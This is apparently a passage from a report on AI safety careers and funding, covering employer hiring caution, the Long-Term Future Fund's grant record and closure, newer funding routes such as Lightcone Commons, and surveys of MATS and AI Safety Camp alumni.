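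The interviewers estimated how much time applicants spend on each post. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, that is 2,000 hours, and people who don't get the job spend all but four of them. Even if nine in ten applications took almost no effort, the serious applicants would still spend 200 hours per post, or five weeks of full-time work.

### Scarce candidates or cautious employers

When jobs attract hundreds of applicants but stay open for months, employers mostly say that suitable people are scarce. Career changers mostly say that employers are too cautious and misjudge experience from outside the field. Either explanation could account for the long vacancies.

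Some people with impressive CVs did poorly in work trials, which seems to support the employers' account, since a trial is better evidence than a CV. But the person who excelled in those trials had a less obviously suitable background, and stood out for setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. If CVs predict performance this badly, an employer who screens by CV is probably rejecting some good people as well as letting through some weak ones.

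There is also direct evidence that employers misread candidates. In the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that in practice rewarded signs of familiarity with the community, such as attending its events, completing its programmes and knowing its vocabulary. An experienced public health worker can care a great deal about AI risk without any of these. Three organisations said they found outside credentials hard to interpret. One recruiter was told to look for taste, judgement and a "unique online presence", none of which had an agreed definition.

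The recruiter who looked into the 27 operations searches initially assumed that experienced people with an interest in AI safety were rare. The recruiter changed their mind after speaking to about 100 people, many of whom had taken several courses and were ready to move. Some had heard nothing after applying, and employers had rejected others at the final stage for cultural fit. This is useful evidence because it went against the recruiter's expectations. However, the earliest referral was only two weeks old and few of the roughly 60 had yet led to an offer, so employers had not confirmed the recruiter's judgement.

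A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* offers a simpler explanation. An employer with 300 to 500 applicants takes the best one, and many others who are nearly as good go without a job. This is surely true of positions that employers fill quickly. It can't explain a position that stays open for six months, because an employer who thought the second-best candidate nearly as good would have hired that person when the first declined.

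Funders also complain of having too few grantmakers, and their hiring offers a test of how firm such requirements are. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled asking why funders did not simply hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for charities. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, had answered that the job needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Hazell has described Coefficient Giving as a first full-time AI safety job after graduate school. Another grantmaker there has written that even junior staff can help develop the organisation's technical strategy. Either the work has become harder, or the requirement is stricter than it needs to be.

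Caution can still be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer plans two years ahead. A good hire adds one unit of work a month, and a bad hire reduces the team's output by one unit a month for six months and then leaves. Hiring someone today who has a 70% chance of being good adds 15 units on average. Searching for six more months to raise that chance to 90% adds 15.6, so the two options are nearly equal. If the search takes eight months, it adds only 13.8, and hiring today is better. But if a bad hire does twice as much damage, hiring today adds only 13.2, compared with 15 for the six-month search.

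A bad hire does more damage when supervisors are scarce, because a struggling researcher takes up supervision that several others need. Some of the caution that career changers complain about therefore results from the shortage that employers describe. None of the interview studies measured how often hires go wrong or how much damage bad hires do, so nobody can show that the usual search is too long or too short.

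Scarcity seems the better explanation for technical research, where a team can take on only as many people as it can supervise, even if it judges every applicant correctly. The case that employers are too cautious is stronger for management and operations, because many experienced people want these jobs, the skills exist in other industries, and employers admit that they have trouble recognising those skills. However, the evidence of excessive caution comes largely from people whom employers had not hired, and some of them may have overestimated how well they suited the work.

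A reader of *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* objected that its interviews were with people in AI safety rather than in mature industries that have dealt with similar hiring problems. The same objection applies to nearly all of this research. Employers who have only hired within one small field may not know which of their difficulties are unusual.

### Remedies and their costs

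Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted four-week work trials solely to assess candidates. They thought such a programme could screen four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship, though it would produce less research. At MATS's rate of $6,400 a month, each trial would cost about $6,000 before housing and computing. Each trial would also need a supervisor, and these employers lack supervisors. People with a permanent job or children might be unable to take part.

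Other interviewees wanted longer assessments, because even three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. The two requests are compatible if employers are assessing different qualities. A month is probably enough to see whether someone writes good code and works well with colleagues. Research taste takes longer to judge, because a question that looked promising in the first week may only turn out to be fruitless in the third month.

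Standard evaluations from mentors would take less work. At the end of a fellowship, each mentor would use the same form to rate the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS thinks this could greatly reduce employers' uncertainty. The mentor already has the information, and the form might take an hour. But keeping the ratings honest would be difficult, because mentors like their fellows and want them to find work. Scores could drift upwards until they were as uninformative as a professor's recommendation letter. A programme could limit this by asking mentors to rank fellows, or by publishing how each mentor's past ratings compared with fellows' later performance, but mentors might then refuse to take part. A mediocre rating early in a career could also hurt someone's job prospects in a small field for years. The forms wouldn't help independent researchers without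 mentors, unless funders paid experienced researchers to review their work.

MATS also recommends giving fellows practice on large shared codebases, and placing people who want to work on policy in government offices and similar institutions. Either would teach skills that employers say are missing. The codebases require computing clusters and engineers to maintain the code, and the placements depend on offices willing to host newcomers.

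Career changers suggested remedies that need less money but more cooperation. One had seen technology companies make an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement, rather than keep looking for someone better. Another cited the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, where graduates in any subject took one national assessment. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. A shared test would spare AI safety applicants repeating similar work for each employer. But independent organisations, unlike agencies of a single government, would first have to agree on what to test.

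### Teams that grew quickly

Some organisations have grown fast despite these constraints. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes how Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, built an alignment team of eight in about four months, hiring seven researchers to start together. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, then graded the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Draganov found this work test and the references by far the most informative parts of the process. He thought the team would have judged research ability about as well with only those two, and that the interviews mainly helped to assess fit.

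The test cost about $10,000, or roughly $1,400 for each researcher hired, which is slightly less than MATS pays one fellow for a week and far less than a month-long trial costs. Anonymous grading also gives an unknown applicant a fair chance at that stage. But graders can't tell from a four-hour proposal whether someone will carry the project through, and the team was too new to know how the hires would turn out.

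Arcadia also had advantages that most new teams lack. It already ran a research programme, LASR Labs, and had worked with the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the team. The researchers work closely with the institute's alignment staff, so Arcadia did not have to find all the senior guidance itself.

The institute (AISI) has grown quickly too. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, and it now reports more than 100 technical staff, though the two figures may not count quite the same jobs. AISI, which describes itself as a startup within government, recruited leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These hires gave it unusually senior people to supervise newcomers. Other organisations could not all do the same at once, because each such leader has to leave a post somewhere else.

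Funders have expanded at a similar pace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. These teams were small, so this growth took only a handful of good hires, but funders recruit some of the same experienced people as research organisations. Robertson, who co-directed Arcadia, was about to join the Coefficient Giving team full-time. Draganov was both research lead and programme manager, and Arcadia was advertising for a senior generalist to help run its team.

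## Funders' records of grants to people outside organisations

Many applicants rejected by employers look for a grant instead. The Long-Term Future Fund has the fullest public record of such grants. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, when it announced that it was closing. EA Funds, the programme that housed it, puts their total value at just under $35 million, or about $42,000 per grant.

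### Nine years of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long Term Future Fund started when few others funded AI safety, and it was small for several years. In early 2019 its managers took applications for about a month, reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and allocated $923,150 in all, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). By the second half of 2021 they were receiving 35 applications a month and had less time for each. They wrote in *December 2021* (2021) that most grants would probably still get only a one-sentence public explanation.

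The busiest period on record ran from January 2022 to April 2023. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. In those sixteen months, the fund paid out more than a third of all the money it ever gave. Applications rose to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The managers accepted 37.4% of them, or 50% of those they didn't reject at first sight. The two rates imply that about a quarter of applications never got a full evaluation.

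An applicant's real chance was probably lower than 37.4%, because at those monthly rates nearly 1,200 applications arrived in the sixteen months, and 327 is 28% of that. The managers may have left withdrawn or undecided applications out of the 37.4% figure. Even 28% is far above the 5.7% of MATS applicants who got an offer in summer 2026, but the fund considered much more varied requests, including some for a laptop or a conference ticket.

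The number of grants also overstates the number of independent researchers. The full $12.16 million would have supported about 90 people at a time on stipends of $100,000 a year, but some of it went to other things, including a new academic group on AI governance ($401,537), MATS ($316,000), large conferences and a novel ($15,000). Some people appear several times. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, appears in five grants between 2020 and 2023, the largest a year's stipend of $220,000.

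Money became scarce at the end of 2022, around the time of the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. The fund's managers raised their standard so much that they would have refused 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

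Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who cover the grants from May 2023 to March 2024, report that the fund's standard peaked around September 2023 and then fell back to its early 2023 level as donations recovered. Someone who received a stipend in spring 2022 might well have got nothing for the same proposal eighteen months later. A rejection was therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability unless one knew the date.

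### How the managers judged a proposal

Most managers worked part-time and spent the rest of their week on research, policy or running an organisation. Each application had one manager in charge. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one manager described estimating the cost-effectiveness of whole classes of grants, such as stipends for independent researchers, and then mostly applying rules of thumb to individual cases.

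Thomas Larsen assessed an application from a team of four who had met at MATS and wanted six months of funding to extend a method for finding out whether a language model represents a statement as true. He asked whether success would help with alignment and how likely the team was to succeed. He expected success to improve monitoring of AI systems slightly, and he thought the team's ideas were reasonable but not amazing. None of the four had an established research record, but strong references from Colin Burns, who had led the original work, and from the researcher John Wentworth made Larsen much more enthusiastic. The fund granted $167,480.

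References mattered even more when a manager could not judge the work. Oliver Habryka recommended a $100,000 grant for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research although he had engaged relatively little with it and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He relied on other people's praise and on Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. Employers rely on similar evidence, so an applicant whom no established researcher knows is at a disadvantage with both funders and employers.

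Habryka was also willing to fund research that he expected to fail. He disagreed with most of Turner's research directions, but thought Turner had produced more insight from them than Habryka had expected. He thought work that proves a funder partly wrong deserves more encouragement than work whose effects the funder already feels sure about. A manager inside an organisation would find it harder to act on that principle, because a team usually has to agree on its goals.

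When managers disagreed, they voted. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, and it passed even though two others who looked closely doubted that it met the standard. The fund tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that a few outstanding grants produce most of the value and that a committee relying on mild agreement would miss them.

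The managers also considered, informally, what applicants would do without a grant. Joseph Bloom asked for $50,000 to continue six months of interpretability research. The manager thought that Bloom would otherwise look for other funding and, if he found none, for an engineering job at a safety organisation. He encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs, because he believed people generally get more done in an organisation than alone, but he expected the competition to be too strong. If Bloom couldn't get a job, paying him to work independently seemed clearly worthwhile. The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on a guess about whether employers would have hired him.

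### Stipends and waiting times

To set a stipend, the manager estimated what the applicant could earn in industry for similar work in the same place, and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. The manager approved the request if the two were close and otherwise adjusted it, more often down than up. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. Bergal and colleagues explain the choice of 70% by saying that a much lower rate would push good researchers into industry, while a higher one might attract people who mainly wanted to be paid without supervision.

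Under this rule, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. Habryka thought that self-employed people need 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the figure is 30%, a stipend of $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $81,000, so the effective pay cut was about 46% rather than 30%.

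Most of the six-month, full-time stipends in the 2023–24 list are between $25,000 and $75,000. Some are far smaller, partly because living costs and industry pay vary by country. In April 2023, for example, Iván Godoy received $6,000 to study and do research full-time for six months and to start a group in Buenos Aires. For comparison, six months at MATS's current rate comes to $38,400.

The median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. Payment could take longer, because the fund only recommended grants, and a host charity then had to check that each was lawful and send the money. When the managers published their report, they had approved Turner's $220,000 and the $98,000 that Jeffrey Ladish had requested to start an organisation, but neither grant had been paid. Such delays are more serious for someone whose previous stipend has just ended than for someone with savings.

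### Why the managers closed the fund

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons for closing it and notes that other managers may disagree with some of them. Many other funders now make small grants for technical research and career changes, so the fund was less unusual than it had been in 2017. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable, including new funding schemes of their own.

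The legal reason matters most for independent researchers. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, and some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make exposed CEA to the most risk, including grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to politics. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh noticed that CEA's constraints had begun to influence which grants he would consider.

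A charity has to use its money for charitable purposes. When it pays another charity, much of the checking is already done, but when it pays one person's living costs, it has to establish that the work itself qualifies. The fund's lawyers had been concerned about this for years. At their request, the 2023 payout report gave the eligibility rules and explained how stipends were set and how paying people to retrain served the fund's charitable aims. Parikh regards CEA's caution as reasonable, and says that EA Funds is working on processes that would make these grants easier. If it succeeds, the difficulty was partly administrative, but otherwise the successor may gradually shift towards funding organisations for the same reason that Parikh did.

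The managers decided to give about $0.9 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so to a successor at CEA and to distribute about $2.8 million themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka runs. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader replied that fees were a lesser problem than personal ties, since many recipients in such a small field will be friends or former colleagues of the people distributing the money. The reader thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

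### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin runs the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund is hiring a second grantmaker. Individuals can apply without an introduction, as they could to the old fund. EA Funds expects very few grants above $300,000.

The new fund's seed money would pay for about eighteen grants of $50,000, whereas the old fund averaged twenty grants a month in its busiest period. The new team hopes to raise several times more. It will not promise a response time until it can keep to one, and has told applicants to expect longer waits in the first few months. The team asks people to judge it by its quarterly reports. It plans to include figures on response times in the first, due by the end of 2026.

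### How Lightcone Commons divides money

When several donors like the same project, each would prefer the others to pay for it, because that leaves more money for the things only they care about. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this problem with a rule for sharing the cost, which its developers had already used to distribute more than $100 million through earlier schemes.

An applicant describes the project, the people involved and what they would do with the money. Evaluators selected by Habryka or a participating funder then rank the projects by funding priority and indicate how much each should get before the next one becomes a better use of money. Funders can rank projects in the same way, or list evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. Software combines the lists. If two funders want to pay for the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away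 in that round.

Suppose Marta, the software engineer from the start, applies for a stipend. One funder is giving away $3 million and follows an evaluator who would give her up to $40,000. Another is giving away $1 million and follows an evaluator who would give her up to $60,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $30,000 and the smaller one pays $10,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $20,000 alone, and Marta gets $60,000. As at the old fund, one evaluator's enthusiasm matters more than general approval, so Marta would still have got money if the first evaluator had disliked her proposal.

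Funders can see almost all the evaluations and simulate the outcome before they commit any money. They pay a 5% fee, of which the evaluators receive 2 percentage points. Evaluators would share $1,200 for Marta's stipend and $20,000 for a grant of $1 million. Reading twenty applications for $50,000 each therefore pays no more than reading one for $1 million, which could tempt evaluators to concentrate on large organisations. However, many of the applications came from the old fund and are small, and an evaluator whose list looks careless may lose the funders who follow it.

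Before the first round, the organisers expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, possibly twice what the old fund paid out in its busiest sixteen months. That forecast covers companies and nonprofits as well as individuals, so it gives little idea of how many stipends to expect. The funders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Applications closed on 22 August 2026, and Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round.

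Rounds happen about every three months. Someone who applied the day after the August deadline would wait until about January 2027 for an answer, five times the old fund's median wait. Some applicants will hear sooner, because funders can give "direct grantors" a budget to spend without waiting for a round. If the next round supports the same project, the first part of that funding refills the direct grantor's budget. This works like regranting with a chance of reimbursement, and it lets a grantor take a risk on someone who can't wait.

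Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* states that individuals anywhere may apply, though sending money to Russia or India is nearly impossible. The platform checks whether a person's work counts as charitable and, if so, offers fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and manages money for a project that isn't itself a charity. The platform thus does work that CEA found burdensome. Applicants whose work doesn't qualify can still get money from funders who aren't limited to charitable grants.

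### Regranting

Regrantors can make grants without a committee, and they can reach people they already know. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. In the cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026, they made 146 grants and spent about $2 million.

About half of those grants were for $5,000 or less. Many paid for a trip to a conference or a few weeks of computing. But most of the money went to organisations and other group projects, and the eight best-funded projects received more than half of it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 of this after asking Forethought to apply.

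Only two grants in that cycle have titles that explicitly mention a person's career. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, made both, giving $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering and $38,000 for "general career support". Together they were 3.5% of the money. Other grants also paid for individuals' time, including two $10,000 grants for three months' work on Inspect, an open-source tool for testing models. Even so, Manifund's regranting looks more like a source of top-ups than a replacement for stipends. Unknown applicants can post proposals for anyone to read, but regrantors don't have to evaluate them.

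### Government and company money

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is much larger. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and later contributions brought the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which is about 7% of all applicants and nearly 60% of those shortlisted.

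Grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, and can come with computing power and expert advice. The institute doesn't specify in its announcement whether people without an institution can apply. It counts applicants by institution, and the three projects it highlights belong to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford. Even if individuals can apply, a newcomer who needs six months' rent would be competing with established research groups for grants sized for those groups.

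AI companies also contribute to the project. OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* and said the money would not influence the selection. This gives researchers some protection from the company's preferences. The AI Safety Fund has a similar arrangement. It began with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, administers it. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the recipients as independent researchers. Here "independent" seems to mean outside the companies, which would include university staff.

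Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gives grants as credits instead of cash. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it offered grants of up to $50,000 each for research on models that anyone can download. The credits pay for Tinker, its service for training such models further. According to the company's *Safety Research Grants*, applicants had to submit a one-page summary and their CVs, and the company promised to review proposals within a week of the September deadline. It also offered regular check-ins for up to six months.

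Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) allow any adult to apply, with or without an organisation, apart from most government employees and people in countries under American sanctions. The credits don't cover living costs, so an independent researcher would also need savings or a stipend. The terms require the company's written approval before anyone publishes work that mentions the company or builds on its materials, so a researcher who discovered something embarrassing about its models would need its permission to publish. This requirement probably applies to most of the work the credits would fund.

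### Routes open to people without an institution

Most of these funders accept individuals, but on very different terms. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers $30,000 to $100,000, computing power and an office in San Francisco or Berlin. It strongly prefers people who will work there in person, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. This is closer to a job than most grants are, because the recipient gets colleagues. But applicants wait about three months after the deadline for a decision, and their projects must use AI as the main tool.

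FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, has $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it funds only people nominated by a trusted expert, because its staff have too little time to evaluate open applications. Coefficient Giving makes career-transition grants to individuals, including one that paid for Bryce Cai's retraining. It also planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a call that closed in April 2025. The call invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and applicants could request as little as the cost of using a commercial model.

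| Route | Open to a person without an institution? | Usual size | What else it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Under $150,000 | Possible introductions and advice |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Depends on evaluators and funders | Fiscal sponsorship for charitable work |
| Manifund, regranting | Yes | About half are $5,000 or less | A regrantor who may know the field well |
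| Coefficient Giving, career grants | Yes | Three to six months of retraining in Cai's case | Varies |
| Foresight Institute | Yes, preferably in person | $30,000–$100,000 | Office, computing power, colleagues |
| FAR.AI | Yes, if an expert nominates them | Varies | Varies |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | Up to $50,000 in credits, no cash | Check-ins for up to six months |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Not specified | £50,000–£1 million | Optional computing power and expert advice |

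Unlike a fellowship, none of these routes reliably provides a mentor who reads the work every week. The funders are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 and all of FAR.AI's $12 million, and Moskovitz's money also reaches applicants through Lightcone Commons. Different people evaluate the applications at each funder, so it is still worth applying to another after a rejection. But if Moskovitz changed his priorities, several of these funders could have less to give at once.

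### Too few people to evaluate grants

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The estimate took 20 minutes and came from someone who wanted readers to consider the job, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The same person expected these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each.

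To spend that much on stipends of $50,000 each, one grantmaker would have to award between 330 and 670 a year, or up to nearly three every working day. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* quotes an Open Philanthropy employee's old guess that each grant took 13 to 75 hours of staff time. Those grants were larger than a typical stipend, but even at 13 hours each, someone working 1,600 hours a year could handle only about 120 stipends, worth $6 million. A grantmaker with $20 million to spend therefore has a strong reason to prefer funding organisations, whatever the merits of individual researchers.

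The shortage also affects who gets considered. The former grantmaker had seen Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that looked good enough, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. FAR.AI's solution was to accept only nominations, which saves time but excludes people without connections. ACX Grants, which covers much more than AI, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists lack of money among the reasons for turning down good ideas, but in some cases the evaluators could not look into a proposal deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it.

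In the Long-Term Future Fund's closing post, Parikh argues that a shortage of people who notice important ideas others have missed and act on them quickly is a bigger obstacle to spending billions well than a shortage of evaluators' hours. He doubts that full-time grantmaking develops this ability, since it leaves little contact with research or with building organisations. His old fund relied on part-timers for that reason, as do regranting and Lightcone Commons. The Transformative AI Fund has chosen full-time staff, partly because they can answer faster.

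Both views can be right about different grants. Placing a billion dollars well may depend on a few people with unusual insight, whereas deciding on a $40,000 stipend mainly requires someone to read the proposal, call the referees and reply within a month, which takes hours. Sharing applications between funders saves some of that time. Lightcone Commons imported most of the old fund's applications, with permission, and Foresight lets applicants share theirs with the platform.

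### Tracing what grantees achieved

Funders' records are incomplete even about who was paid. Of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees in 2022 and early 2023, 52 asked it to leave their grants out of its public reports, and others appear without a name. The stated purposes of the grants are mostly the applicants' own words from before they started, so an entry such as "Six months to write a paper on interpretability" doesn't show whether the paper ever appeared.

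The managers followed up a few grants in more detail. Zhang and colleagues describe a $1,500 grant that paid for Joshua Clymer's computing on his first technical safety project, which led to a published paper and a benchmark for how well models generalise instructions. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford. He produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He also finished the degree early, which saved the fund some of the money. These outcomes are good, but the managers selected them as interesting examples for a report aimed at donors, and Mukobi already had excellent grades and experience before the grant.

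The fund paid independent researchers to work on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks down the activity inside a language model into features that people can interpret. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of these researchers, and called their work and Anthropic's some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. If Zhang was right, a few cheap stipends helped produce both important research and employees for a leading company.

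Zhang doesn't name the people Anthropic hired. The most likely candidates in the list of grants are Logan Smith, who received $40,000 in October 2023 to continue work on sparse autoencoders, and Hoagy Cunningham, who received $35,923 that month for a paper on a closely related project. Aidan Ewart received $7,929 for part-time interpretability research. He was still on a grant in March 2024, when the fund paid to extend his MATS project. The list doesn't give grantees' later employers, so it can't confirm any of the hires. The report also describes Smith's grant as money for language-model tools, but that was the purpose of a different $40,000 grant he received in January 2022.

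The value of the research is also disputed. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft objected that Anthropic's work, published at around the same time, was much more valuable. In this person's view, only Anthropic's results were strong enough to justify other researchers building on them. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

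If Anthropic did hire some of them, the stipends may have helped by giving these researchers time to produce work that the company noticed. But Cunningham was also at MATS, which could equally have provided the training and contacts, and Anthropic might have hired such people anyway.

The fund's private records could help separate these explanations. Its managers gave applications numerical ratings and raised their standard for funding at the end of 2022, so people with nearly the same ratings got money in early 2022 and nothing in 2023. Someone with access to the ratings could compare how many people in each group now do AI safety research. The comparison would be imperfect, because the managers may have become stricter in their ratings and because interest in AI grew rapidly in 2023, which changed the job market. It would still be better evidence of a stipend's effect than another list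 of successful grantees, and at a few hours per person it would probably cost less than a single year's stipend.

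## What fellows and grantees report about their careers

Funders' records contain little about what grantees did after their grants ended. Several fellowships have asked their alumni about this, and some researchers have written about living on grants.

### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on AI control or on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

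That figure combines people in quite different positions. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in the field and 29% did alignment research independently. MATS did not report how many of the independent researchers had a stipend and how many were living on savings. The two groups also overlap. One respondent was back at university, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project, and could reasonably have chosen either description.

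A little over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Posting there is a lower bar than publishing a conference paper. In the same survey, 78% thought that if they hadn't attended MATS, they would "possibly" or "probably" not have produced their publication, though "possibly" is weak evidence that the programme made the difference. Only 8% thought MATS had made the work much better.

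At MATS, 63% of surveyed alumni had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser. Peers were the most valuable part of the programme, or a significant part of its value, for 82% of alumni, compared with 72% for mentors. Even so, 46% said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators, and 39% from job recommendations. A stipend alone does not provide these contacts or recommendations.

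### How much the missing replies could matter

Of the alumni who replied, 78% had stayed in the field. Because 54% of alumni did not reply, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. It would be 36% if none of the missing alumni had stayed (0.78 × 0.46) and 90% if all of them had (36% + 54%). The table applies the same calculation to the survey's other main results.

| Result | Among those who replied | If true of no one else | If true of everyone else |
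|---|---|---|---|
| Working on alignment or control | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Employed or interning in the field | 49% | 23% | 77% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 13% | 67% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |
| Met a collaborator at MATS | 63% | 29% | 83% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field are probably less interested in answering its surveys. The late replies offer slight evidence of this. Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful, and two of them answered only in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. According to MATS's published job descriptions, two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one of these also worked on alignment, and the third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety.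 These numbers are too small to support any conclusion about the alumni who never replied.

Looking people up is a better check. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS answered that the survey data were incomplete and that it was researching where each person had ended up. In 2025 MATS announced that 80% of alumni who graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security. If this figure came from looking up everyone, it suggests that alumni who did not answer the 2024 survey stayed in the field about as often as those who did. But MATS did not explain its method, and public profiles are least reliable for independent researchers, because anyone can claim to be one and no employer can confirm it.

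The 2025 announcement also reported more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, some too recently to be included in the count, so at least 44% of the older alumni had such jobs. This is close to the survey's 49% and easier to verify, because whether someone works at an organisation is a matter of fact.

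More recently, MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* reports that 79% of all its alumni work in AI safety. MATS now has over 700 alumni, around 250 of whom became alumni within little more than a year. Most fellows now receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, so some recent alumni may count as working in AI safety because MATS is still paying them. The figure for alumni who finished at least two years ago would be more informative.

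MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, but the employment figures are best ignored. It received 123 replies, a response rate of roughly 27%, so even if every respondent had worked in AI safety, they would make up little more than a quarter of alumni. In the analysis, which covers 106 of the replies, the share of each cohort at an AI safety organisation is 83% to 100% in the table but 50% to 80% or more in the text. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the most recent cohort as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), which is hard to believe.

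The same survey is more useful on how MATS had helped. Thirty-two people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Connections and references were thus common answers too, which fits what employers say about how they hire.

### Evaluations of other programmes

Tracing people's careers can give quite a different answer from asking them. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks. Only 24 of 249 participants answered a survey for Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, and four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The true share of all participants could be anywhere from 1.6%, if the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't answer, to 92%, if it was pivotal for all of them.

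Arb therefore researched the careers of 101 participants in three of the camps, whether or not they had replied to the survey. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting the camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed, less than half the share in the survey. The two methods measured slightly different things, but the gap is what one would expect if people with a success story are more likely to reply.

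Arb's tracing relied on publications, so it would have missed a participant who became an engineer or a research manager. Arb itself judged whose careers had changed, and the camp's organisers had commissioned the work. One of Arb's co-founders is also a former participant, whom the assessment presents as a typical success.

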